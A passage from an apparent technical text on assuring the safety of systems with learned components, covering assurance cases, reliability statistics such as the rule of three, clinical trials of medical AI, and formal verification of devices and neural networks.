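Leveson's alternative works best where experience has shown which steps to prescribe. Developers have much less of that experience with learned components, which is also why Adler and Kläs consider assurance cases suitable for new technologies. For example, a fixed list of tests for the arm's camera could easily leave out gloved hands. But inexperience also makes bias more dangerous, because reviewers are less likely to know what a company has left out. To counter bias, Hawkins has developers challenge their own argument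 each time they break down a claim, and record the challenges and answers. This raises doubts while the design can still change, but the developers still want the product to succeed, so his method also includes independent review.

### Assurance 2.0 and the search for defeaters

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) require an assurance case to include a search for defeaters, much as safety engineering requires a search for hazards. Developers can look for defeaters by writing a *countercase*, an argument that the system is unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby also want each step of the argument to be *deductive*, meaning that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be. "We have controlled every hazard in the log, so the arm is safe" fails this test because the log may be incomplete. The developers must also claim that the log is complete and find evidence for it.

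Evidence has to meet a stricter standard as well. It must be more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. One measure of its weight is

weight = (P(e|c) − P(e|not c)) ÷ (P(e|c) + P(e|not c))

where P(e|c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e|not c) the probability if it is false. Suppose the claim is that the camera detects workers whatever they wear, and the doubt concerns grey overalls. In a test where everyone wears an orange vest, a good network passes with a probability of 0.95, but so does a network that cannot see grey overalls. The weight is zero, however many people take part. If the flawed network would pass a test with grey overalls only 5% of the time, passing that test has a weight of 0.9.

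Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend rough judgements such as "low" or "high" over numbers. That seems wise, since *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any proposed method of calculating confidence gives trustworthy results in practice. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score based on the number of defeaters, or doubts, resolved out of the total, but this is no better because a team could raise its score by listing trivial doubts and answering them.

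In Assurance 2.0, an open defeater blocks approval. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that the claim it affects and every claim above it count as unsupported until the developers refute the defeater or accept it as a remaining doubt. The failure to detect gloved hands would therefore block the arm's approval even if every other test went well. A company could still accept a serious doubt too readily, but it would have to record that decision in writing.

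### The missing theories

Even an honest search for defeaters may not be enough for AI. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that AI assurance lacks theories from which engineers can predict behaviour with adequate confidence. By a theory they mean an accepted reason for inferring something useful from a measurement. Aviation has one for a demanding kind of software test called MC/DC. If software passes the tests, the theory lets engineers conclude that it contains no unreachable code. Engineers can measure that a neural network detected 999 of 1,000 people in a set of recordings, but they lack a theory that lets them conclude it will detect people in the factory next year.

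Statistics provides part of the link. If the recordings are a random sample of the approaches the arm will face, the test result supports a prediction. The argument still lacks a way to predict behaviour when the approaches differ from the sample, for instance after the company changes its uniforms. Bloomfield and Rushby say that random tests, robustness checks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) deliver "very low confidence" on their own. Besides the guarded designs described earlier, they suggest adding a second, independently built component, but they warn against assuming that the two will fail independently.

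Better theories of neural networks would not make up for flawed safety requirements or missed hazards. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. The accidents came from flaws in the requirements or in the hazard analysis behind them. In the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the requirements did not deal properly with a single faulty sensor. The robot arm's assurance case could fail in the same way if nobody had considered that workers might reach in from behind a crate.

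### Reusable templates for AI

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 112 studies and found three recurring weaknesses. Many safety cases claim that a system is "no worse" than another without establishing how safe the other is or setting a numerical limit. Many do not state how recent, independent or reproducible their evidence is. At most 10% of the studies connect claims to monitoring after deployment.

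Each of their templates requires developers to fill these gaps by specifying the comparison or limit, the quality of the evidence, and the changes that trigger a new check. They also offer patterns for four common problems: developers discover new abilities or risks during testing, no correct answers exist to test against, the system keeps changing, or several safety limits apply at once. The pattern for changing systems would suit the arm. Its assurance case would list retraining, a new camera and new uniforms as events that reopen the claim about detection, and would require a comparison with the previous version before the arm returns to service.

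Lee and colleagues try out the pattern for cases where correct answers are missing on a government system in which GPT-4o replaces one of two people who score bids for contracts. On 200 synthetic bids, the AI's and a human's scores were inconsistent 2.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for two humans. They conclude that the new process is no worse. But the difference of 0.2 percentage points is less than half a bid, and two reviewers can agree on a wrong score. The example shows how to fill in the template but does not test whether the template makes systems safer, and a wrong score doesn't hurt anyone. For the arm, the developers would also have to show that the older system used for comparison was itself safe enough.

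## What testing and clinical trials can show

The robot arm's assurance case depends on a test showing that the camera misses at most 1 person in 1,000. Suppose workers approach the arm 500 times and the camera detects them every time. A camera that misses 1 person in 500, twice the limit, would still have about a 37% chance of detecting all 500. The company therefore has to calculate how many approaches without a miss the test needs.

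### The rule of three

If each trial fails with probability p and the trials do not affect one another, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that remains plausible, engineers look for the p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

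p ≈ 3/n

A run of n trials without a failure gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n, meaning that any higher rate would have produced at least one failure in at least 95% of such runs. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations without complications.

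A diagnostic tool that catches all 300 pneumonia cases in a test may therefore still miss 1% of cases in general. Only patients who have pneumonia count toward the 300, so if 1 chest X-ray in 20 shows the disease, the test needs about 6,000 X-rays. The table applies the rule to other claims. The mileage for cars comes from *Certified Control* (2021).

| Claim | Evidence needed, with no failures |
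|---|---|
| The tool misses under 1% of pneumonias | 300 patients with pneumonia |
| The camera misses under 1 person in 1,000 | 3,000 approaches |
| The arm's stop function fails less than once in a million hours | 3 million hours, about 340 years on one arm |
| Driverless cars cause under about 1 death per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |

A thousand arms could log 3 million hours in about four months. The earlier figure for the same integrity level, one million hours, was lower because it gave only even odds.

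A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so if the camera misses one person, the company needs about 4,700 approaches instead of 3,000. The company also has to count every test it runs. A camera exactly at the limit passes a 3,000-approach test 5% of the time, but if the company can start over after each failed test, the camera has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten tests.

### When the assumptions fail

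The rule assumes that trials are independent, that test conditions match use, and that the system stays the same. Learned components put all of these assumptions in doubt.

The arm's camera could take 3,000 pictures of one worker in two minutes, but they would count as only one approach. Medical data can have the same problem. If 300 X-rays come from 100 patients, and the network gets each patient's X-rays all right or all wrong, they count as only 100 cases and the bound is 3%.

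Failures also cluster in use. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains that a system's inputs can drift into a region that it handles badly and stay there for a while. A car that drives into fog, for example, may make a string of mistakes. Easy conditions can also produce long runs of success. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) calculates the lowest confidence that an assessor can justify if she has some doubt that test outcomes are independent. As clean results accumulate, this confidence first rises, then falls towards zero, because a poor system in a long easy stretch would produce the same record. This suggests that the assessor should look for varied conditions as well as more hours, though a worst-case calculation is no reason to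 stop testing early.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use. Suppose the company runs all 3,000 test approaches on the day shift and sees no misses. In actual use, one approach in five happens at night, when workers wear grey overalls and the camera misses 2% of them. The overall miss rate is then at least 0.4%, four times the limit, and more daytime tests would not reveal the problem. The company could test each shift separately, but only if somebody suspects that the shift matters. With a neural network, it is hard to know in advance which differences matter.

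Updates undermine the remaining assumption. Salako and Muhammad apply their results only to periods between significant software updates or changes of environment. If the makers retrain the arm's network every month, a thousand arms log about 730,000 hours on each version. Even a month without failures supports only an upper bound of about 4 failures per million hours. Using evidence from the previous version requires a separate argument that the new one is no worse.

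### The limits of testing for very high reliability

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined how much anyone can learn about highly reliable software by running it. Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the observer knows nothing else about it. The chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is

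t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this gives even odds, as in Bloomfield and Rushby's rule of thumb. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another million hours without failure is about 1 in 1,000.

Finding and fixing bugs brings diminishing returns, because the bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini analysed one command and control system that, after 40 failures, had been tested for 22 times the estimated average time to its next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. They also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Fixing a bug can also introduce a new one.

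A maker's good track record gives only limited assurance about its next product. If its last n products all met their target, and nothing else is known about its methods, the chance that the next one will too is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes, the chance of failure is still 1 in 10, even if the new product closely resembles the old ones.

Littlewood and Strigini conclude that the obstacle is a shortage of evidence, which better statistics cannot fix. One solution is to design the surroundings so that nobody has to rely on complex software to that degree. They report that UK nuclear guidelines never assumed that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. The packing arm's redesign took the same approach by slowing the arm, which lowered the camera's target to a level the company can test.

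### What earlier evidence and simulation can add

Companies rarely start with no knowledge of a system. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, describe a cautious way to use what they know, called *conservative Bayesian inference*. Before the test, the assessor states only how confident she is (θ) that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious target (ε). The method then considers every set of beliefs that fits this statement and uses the least favourable one. If n trials produce no failures, her confidence that the rate is at most p is at least

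θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose that, before testing, the arm's assessor is 90% confident that the camera misses at most 1 person in 10,000. She then needs about 830 clean approaches, not 3,000, to be 95% confident that it misses at most 1 in 1,000. If she starts at 50%, she needs about 3,300, slightly more than under the rule of three. Her confidence is a probability that the claim is true, unlike confidence in the rule of three. The saving depends on how well she can justify the 90%. According to Zhao and colleagues, support could come from simulation, verified safety subsystems, or how often similar systems turned out to be sound. Even with such evidence, some targets remain too strict to verify.

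The level of detail in the records also affects how many correct results an assessor needs. Salako and Muhammad give an example in which a monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct classifications. An assessor who considers whether the monitor missed a danger or raised a false alarm may need about 10 trillion more correct results to regain her confidence, which is about a thousand times as many as she would need if she ignored the type of failure.

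Engineers can run many more tests in simulation than on a real robot, but the simulator may be wrong. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) proposes combining many simulated runs with a few real ones. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses a similar method. Engineers run a random sample of the tasks both in simulation and on the real robot, then use the average difference to correct the simulated result. Suppose a robot arm packs 96% of boxes successfully in 10,000 simulated runs. On 100 further tasks run both ways, it succeeds in 95% of the simulated runs and 91% of the real ones. Subtracting this 4-point difference gives a corrected estimate of 92%, with a margin of error that allows for the small number of real runs.

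This works well for estimating an average success rate, but poorly for rare dangers that the simulator leaves out. If the real camera misses 1 person in 1,000 and the simulated one misses nobody, 100 paired runs have about a 90% chance of showing no difference.

### From stored cases to randomised trials

Medical researchers usually begin with a *retrospective test*, running the AI on stored cases whose outcomes they already know. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, did this with earlier mammograms from 429 women who were later diagnosed with cancer between two screening rounds. Two radiologists checked whether the AI had marked the right place. Such a test can show that the AI might have caught some of these cancers, but not whether radiologists would have acted on its marks. Because every woman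 in the sample had cancer, it also can't show how many healthy women the AI would have flagged.

*External validation* tests the AI on patients from hospitals that did not supply its training data, which can expose shortcuts and distribution shift. In a *reader study*, clinicians interpret cases with and without the AI, as in the experiments on explanations described earlier. This measures how the clinician and the AI perform together, but participants know they are being tested, and disease is often far more common among the cases than in normal practice. A *randomised trial* assigns patients by chance to care with or without the AI. This tends to balance known and unknown differences between the groups, so researchers can attribute a difference in outcomes to the AI if chance is unlikely to explain it.

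### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US maker of hospital record software, released a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. The main measure was the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic, the model's developer, had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but in this study it was 0.63. At the alert level studied, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), although it raised alerts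 for 18% of all hospitalisations. About 12% of those alerts were correct.

The drop was due partly to different patients and partly to how Epic had defined sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model built on that definition can score well by recognising cases that doctors have already noticed. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that was less useful to hospitals and patients. The validation therefore exposed a flaw in the specification as well as in the model's accuracy. AUCs elsewhere ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

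In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can adjust using their own past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. The score at which it caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan but 37 at Emory, in Atlanta, so Michigan would have caught fewer cases using Emory's threshold. Even with site-specific thresholds, staff would have to assess four to eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

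The new version is clearly better, but the study measured prediction, not whether alerts saved lives. The study also excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each site, because those patients met the criteria within an hour of their first evaluation and had no blood count yet. According to Epic, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model in August 2025.

### The MASAI mammography trial

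The Swedish MASAI trial provides some of the strongest evidence for a medical AI system. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In AI-supported screening, an AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

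The main outcome was *interval cancer*, a cancer diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some of these are cancers the radiologists missed. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse than standard screening, which the researchers defined in advance as a rate of interval cancers no more than 20% higher, after allowing for chance.

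| Result | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection figures come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper. The AI also cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

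The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below the limit of 1.20, so the trial met its goal. The university's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", overstates the result if it means that AI caused the reduction. The groups had 82 and 93 interval cancers, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the true effect could be an increase of up to 18%. Gommers, quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), said the study was not large enough to show superiority.

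The increase in sensitivity is better supported statistically, but harder to interpret. Every cancer found at screening raises sensitivity, including any that would never have harmed the woman. The expert panel considers most of the extra cancers unlikely to be of this kind, because they were mainly small, invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The reported outcomes do not include deaths from breast cancer, so they cannot show whether earlier detection saved lives.

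The trial also tested only one version of one product. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version, Transpara 1.7, with version 2.1 on stored mammograms from Norway. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. It may well work better in practice, but a hospital that installs it is relying on a retrospective test as well as the trial.

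Even a trial in which about 53,000 women had AI-supported screening can show little about very rare harms. By the rule of three, a harm that affected none of them could still affect as many as 1 woman in 18,000.

### A proposal for statistical certification

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose certifying AI systems by sampling their behaviour, without access to code or weights. A public authority would first set an acceptable failure probability (δ) and a range of disturbances the system must tolerate (ε), such as glare up to a certain strength. Testers would then check whether the system's failure probability stays within the limit.

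To test a network that detects pedestrians, testers start with a picture it classifies correctly and disturb it at random many times. Each time, they record the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, sometimes after rescaling, the testers use the curve to calculate how often the confidence in a wrong answer would cross a set threshold. They repeat this for many pictures, average the results and add a margin of error.

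The certificate therefore bounds the average chance that a random disturbance of the chosen kind turns a correct classification into a wrong one. It does not bound the rate of accidents or of all misclassifications. The method starts only from correct answers, so a pedestrian whom the network misses in an undisturbed picture would not count. The bound also depends on representative pictures, realistic disturbances and scores that fit the bell curve. Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks and conditions outside the agreed range.

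In cited tests on small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, the method's estimates were within 1 percentage point of exact calculations. The method took under 16 minutes, while the exact calculations took hours. In a test of language models given text with typing errors, it estimated robustness at 94.44% and 93.94%, when the true values were 94.61% and 93.84%. The scores in such tests often don't follow a bell curve, so the estimates can be accurate without having a formal guarantee.

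These errors are small for a system allowed to fail 5% of the time, but enormous compared with the limit that Levy and Perl choose for their main example, an automatic braking system that may fail once in a billion hours. They describe how its certification would work but report no measurements. To set the margin of error, they use Hoeffding's inequality, under which the number of pictures needed for 99% confidence is roughly

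n = ln(100) / (2t²)

where t is the margin. For a margin of one in a billion, n is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, and a camera taking 25 pictures a second would need some three billion years to collect them. For a margin of 1 in 1,000, n is about 2.3 million. The robot arm's camera takes that many in just over a day, though pictures from a single day would be far from independent.

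## Formal verification of designs and software

Testing only samples a system's behaviour. A tester can confirm that the pump refuses a dose that would bring the hourly total to 2.1 millilitres, but the pump can receive more sequences of doses, pauses and alarms than anyone could try. *Formal verification* aims to cover all of them with a mathematical proof. Engineers build a *model* of the system's possible states and how it moves between them. They write the specification in logic instead of English, and prove that every behaviour of the model satisfies it. If the real system behaves like the model, the proof rules out any violation of the specification, whereas 3,000 approaches without a miss still allow a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 by the rule of three.

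Other industries have used such proofs for decades. *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the driverless trains on Line 14 of the Paris Métro, whose developers proved the logic of the control software instead of testing each unit of code. The paper reports no faults since the line opened in 1998. Engineers also formally analysed the control software of NASA's Deep Space 1 probe before its launch and found five timing errors that, according to the developers, tests would not have caught. Similar errors still interrupted the probe's work in flight, so the analysis evidently had not removed them all. Three of the paper's contributors work for a company that sells formal verification, which gives them a reason to emphasise successes.

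### Model checking a robot by hand

In *model checking*, a program explores every state that a model can reach. Take the packing arm with its original laser scanner, and give its model three states. In "moving", the arm is moving and the scanner detects nobody. In "person near", the arm is still moving but the scanner has just detected someone. In "stopped", the arm is still. Each new scan takes the arm to its next state, and the designer's first draft has these rules:

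| Current state | If the next scan is clear | If the next scan detects someone |
|---|---|---|
| Moving | Moving | Person near |
| Person near | (blank) | Stopped |
| Stopped | Moving | Stopped |

The designer left one cell blank because she assumed that a person near the arm would still be there at the next scan. When no rule applies, the arm carries on as before, so a clear scan returns it from "person near" to "moving".

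The specification is that whenever a person is near, the robot is stopped in the next step. In *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about sequences of events, this becomes

G (person near → X stopped)

where G means "at every step", the arrow means "implies" and X means "in the next step".

The checker starts from "moving". After one scan, the arm is in "moving" or "person near". From "person near", a second detection leads to "stopped", as the rule requires, but a clear scan leads back to "moving", which breaks the rule. The checker reports this path as a *counterexample*: moving, person near, moving. In the factory, a worker's leg might appear in one scan and disappear behind a crate in the next, and the arm would not stop. A test in which volunteers walk up to the arm and stand there would not reveal the fault.

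The designer adds the missing transition by writing "stopped" in the blank cell, then runs the checker again. Both transitions out of "person near" now lead to "stopped", so the property holds. The arm only ever passes through these three states, so checking six transitions covers runs of any length.

Larger models are harder to check because the number of states multiplies with each new detail. Twenty signals that can each be on or off give more than a million combinations. Engineers call this problem *state explosion*, and they often have to simplify a model before a checker can handle it.

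### Theorem proving and proof assistants

The volume a pump has delivered can take infinitely many values, so no program could visit them one by one. *Theorem proving* reasons about all the values at once. Let v be the volume delivered in the past 60 minutes. To prove that v never exceeds 2 millilitres, an engineer can argue as follows:

- When the pump starts, v is 0.
- As time passes, old doses drop out of the 60 minutes, so v can only fall or stay the same.
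- Before delivering a dose d, the software checks that v + d is at most 2, and otherwise refuses. After the dose, v is therefore still at most 2.

No event can take v from an allowed value to a forbidden one, so the limit holds for doses of any size in any order. The proof also exposes the assumption that v really is 0 at the start. If a nurse switches the pump off and on again and the software resets v to 0, the patient could receive 4 millilitres in an hour.

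A *proof assistant* is a program that checks each step of such an argument and fills in many steps itself. PVS and Isabelle are widely used examples. People still have to guide the proof, often by finding a statement that remains true after every event, as "v is at most 2" does here. Model checkers need less guidance and return a counterexample when a property fails, but they work less well on very large or infinite models.

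Engineers can also prove properties of the program itself. Malhotra and colleagues explain that engineers give each unit of code a *contract*, which states what the unit requires from the rest of the program and what it guarantees in return. Tools then turn the code and its contract into logical statements for a prover. A simpler technique, *static analysis*, can prove without any specification that code never divides by zero or reads outside an array.

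### Proofs and faults in medical devices

Infusion pumps became a common subject for this work because of their poor safety record. The FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving them from 2005 to 2009, and companies carried out 87 recalls (Lee, 2011, *Toward the model-based development of a GPCA reference implementation*).

In *Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software*, Kim, Ayoub and colleagues (2011) started with a reference design and 97 safety requirements from the FDA for pumps that let patients request extra doses of painkiller. The team, which included FDA staff, translated the design by hand into a model with more than 50 states and 100 transitions. They could express and check only 20 of the 97 requirements.

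| Outcome | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proved for the model | 20 | No extra dose during the start-up self-test |
| The design lacked the necessary detail | 23 | Recalculate the remaining drug before every extra dose |
| Unsuited to logic, but possible to check on a finished pump | 31 | Put the date and time on every log entry |
| Too vague, or about the pump's surroundings | 23 | Interruptions at low flow rates "should be minimal" |

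All 20 properties held, but only after the team added time limits that the design lacked, such as an alert when a nurse stops halfway through entering a dose. One proved property was weaker than the original requirement that the self-test finish within a set time. The model did not contain the steps of the self-test, so the team instead proved that the pump raises an alarm if the test takes too long.

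Masci, Zhang and colleagues (2014) later found serious faults in a pump that had been on the market. In *Formal Verification of Medical Device User Interfaces Using PVS*, they translated about 2,000 lines of its code into the language of PVS and tried to prove that pressing the decimal point key always either registers the point or produces an error. The proof failed because the pump did not accept fractions for numbers of 100 or more and ignored the key without warning. A nurse who typed 100.1 would therefore get 1001, about ten times the intended number.

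The team found three more faults. The pump cut 10.09 to 10 and accepted the mistyped 9.9.1 as 9.91, both without warning. It also rejected 200.1 as too high, although its limit was 1,200. All four faults occurred on the real pump, and a pump from another manufacturer had similar ones. Masci, Oladimeji and colleagues used the same approach to identify 30 design issues in nine commercial devices from six manufacturers (*Using PVSio-web to demonstrate software issues in medical user interfaces*).

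Proofs can also show when a new feature breaks an older one. A pacemaker sends electrical pulses to a heart that beats too slowly. In *Modeling and Verification of a Dual Chamber Implantable Pacemaker*, Jiang, Pajic and colleagues modelled a pacemaker together with a heart that could beat at any moment. They proved that the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers, never go more than 1,000 milliseconds without a beat, and that the pacemaker never paces them within 400 milliseconds of the previous beat.

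They then added a feature that stops the pacemaker from following the upper chambers when these beat too fast. The model still met the 400-millisecond rule but now broke the 1,000-millisecond rule. The counterexample showed that when the feature switched off, a different timer took over and could deliver the next pulse up to 150 milliseconds late. This failure shows why engineers have to repeat old proofs after a change. The model was based on descriptions published by the manufacturer, Boston Scientific, so the result does not establish that pacemakers in patients have this fault.

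### Formal evidence from robot software models

Repeating proofs and updating the assurance case by hand takes time, and people can forget to do it. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) automate much of this work in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*. An engineer writes each requirement by filling in a sentence template with events from a model of the robot's software. A program turns the sentence into a logical statement, and the engineer runs a model checker or proof assistant on it. Another program then adds the result to the assurance case, replacing any older result. It also records failed checks, which makes it harder for a company to omit them.

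The team applied the method to 12 properties of four robots. One robot sprays paint using a high voltage, which can cause sparks and start a fire. Its controller must set the voltage to zero when the main power supply fails. The logical statement of this requirement is weaker. It forbids the controller from doing anything else first but sets no deadline, so a controller that froze when the power failed would satisfy it.

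Another robot delivers mail between eight offices and can run out of battery on the way. The diagram of its movement and battery control has only 8 states, but the model checker must also track details such as position and charge, which produces 643,972 states. Each check took about 40 to 44 seconds. The third robot is an underwater vehicle. The model checker could not handle its safety monitor because the model contains real numbers, so Isabelle proved that the monitor can never reach a state with no way forward. The fourth robot unscrews laptop screens.

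Some of the properties demonstrate the method but do not show that the robot is dependable, so they would not reassure a hospital that wanted to buy a delivery robot. For the mail robot, the team checked that the chance of running out of power at any particular office is below 50%. A robot could meet this requirement and still be certain to run out somewhere, for instance with a 12.5% chance at each of the eight offices. Another property requires only that there is at least one possible route on which the robot does not get stuck.

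The time savings also depend on how often the software changes. Yan and colleagues estimate that filling in a template takes 5 to 10 minutes, compared with 3 to 10 minutes to write the logic and another minute or two to update the assurance case. The first round may therefore save little time, but engineers can rerun the same checks after every change to the model. All four models were small, and the team has not yet tried the method on an industrial project.

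### Three gaps in every proof

Malhotra and colleagues warn that a proof is only as meaningful as its requirements and model, although they also write that formal verification leaves "nothing to chance". Every proof leaves three gaps: the specification may omit a hazard, the model may differ from the machine, and the proof tool may be wrong.

The specification for the corrected robot arm covers stopping but not restarting. Suppose the scanner detects a worker twice and the arm stops. If she then leans behind a crate and the next scan is clear, the arm can start moving while she is still within reach, without violating the specification. Kim and colleagues' proofs had a similar gap. Their model left out the user interface, so the proofs could not have revealed a pump that turns 100.1 into 1001.

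Hazard analysis can fill such gaps. If the arm's designers ask what happens when it restarts too early, they can add a second property, that a stopped arm moves again only after someone presses a reset button outside its reach. *A comprehensive safety engineering approach for software-intensive systems based on STPA* (2016) combines hazard analysis with software verification because verification does not directly address safety concerns. Designers can also let users try the model. Masci and Oladimeji's team turned their models into on-screen devices with working buttons, so that clinicians could see what each key did without reading logic.

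A model can also leave out something that happens in the real world. After a pacemaker triggers a beat in the lower chambers of the heart, the signal sometimes travels back to the upper ones. The pacemaker treats it as a new natural beat and paces again, and this loop can keep the heart racing. Jiang and colleagues looked for this known hazard in their model and did not find it, because their model heart had no backward path. Once they added one, the loop appeared, and they could prove that a correction algorithm ends it. They knew the path was missing only because doctors had already seen the problem in patients. The opposite error causes false alarms. *Towards the Emulation of the Cardiac Conduction System for Pacemaker Testing* (2016) explains that simplified heart models may behave in ways that no real heart can, so engineers have to check any problem they find against a more detailed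 model.

The usual remedy is *conformance testing*, in which engineers give the model and the machine the same inputs and compare their behavior. Kim and colleagues needed it because they had generated most of their code from the model but had written the connections to the pump's hardware by hand. In one test, they paused an infusion for longer than the limit and confirmed that the pump raised the alarm. These tests cover only a sample of the possible inputs, so the match between the model and the machine is less certain than the proof about the model.

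For the arm, the most important difference between the model and the real machine may be in how people are detected. If its makers replace the scanner with a camera and a neural network, the same proof shows only that the arm stops when the network reports a person, not that it stops whenever a person is there. The next section covers proofs about the network itself.

Proof tools are programs and can have bugs. For example, a faulty model checker might ignore any transition that leads back to a state it has already visited. It would then never examine the step from "person near" to "moving" in the arm's first draft, and would report the dangerous design as correct. Engineers can look for such bugs by deliberately deleting a transition and confirming that the checker reports an error. They can also use a second tool, as Yan and colleagues propose for a robot that detects dangerous gases. Both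 a model checker and Isabelle support the claim that the robot never gets stuck.

Isabelle has a further safeguard, a small core program that must accept every step of a proof. A bug in the much larger part that searches for proofs may waste time, but it cannot make the core accept an invalid step. Neither safeguard helps if an earlier program translates the requirement wrongly, because the tools would then prove the wrong statement. Yan and colleagues therefore compared some of their automatically generated statements with versions that experts wrote by hand, and both gave the same results in every case.

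## Proving properties of neural networks

To prove a property of a neural network itself, researchers choose a set of allowed inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, then try to show that no allowed input leads to a forbidden output. For the learned pump, the allowed inputs could be all readings in which the patient takes fewer than 8 breaths a minute, and the forbidden outputs could be all drug rates above zero.

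Such proofs are possible because a trained network computes its output by arithmetic with fixed weights, so anyone who has the weights can write out the whole formula from input to output. But the formula differs between regions of the input space, and a large network can have far too many regions to check one by one.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Each unit in the networks described earlier passes on a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. The usual name for this rule is *ReLU*, short for "rectified linear unit", so ReLU(3) is 3 and ReLU(−3) is 0. Take a network with two such units and one input, x, between 0 and 1:

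y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

The specification is that y never exceeds 0.5. A few trials support it, since y is 0.25 at x = 0.25, 0.5 at x = 0.5 and 0.25 at x = 0.75. But trials cannot rule out a higher value between the tested inputs.

The quickest way to cover every x is to track the lowest and highest value of each unit. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. The sum 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU also lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the smallest value of the second unit from the largest value of the first gives y ≤ 1. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the specification, because it combines values that cannot occur together. The first unit is 1 only when x = 1, while the second is 0 only when x is at most 0.5.

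Splitting the inputs at 0.5 removes the problem:

- If x is at most 0.5, then 2x − 1 is zero or negative and the second unit gives 0. So y = x, which is at most 0.5.
- If x is at least 0.5, both units pass on their sums. So y = x − (2x − 1) = 1 − x, which is again at most 0.5.

The two cases cover every allowed x, which proves the specification. The proof works because it keeps y as an expression in x. Keeping only the lowest and highest values would still give y ≤ 1 for the upper half, and splitting that half into pieces 0.01 wide would lower the bound only to 0.51.

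A well-chosen straight line can avoid the split altogether. ReLU(z) is never less than z/2, whether z is positive or negative. Replacing the second unit with this line can therefore only raise y, so

y ≤ x − (2x − 1)/2 = 0.5

The slope of the line matters. The lines 0 and z are also never above ReLU(z), but using either would bring the bound back to 1.

### Solvers, bound propagation and cost
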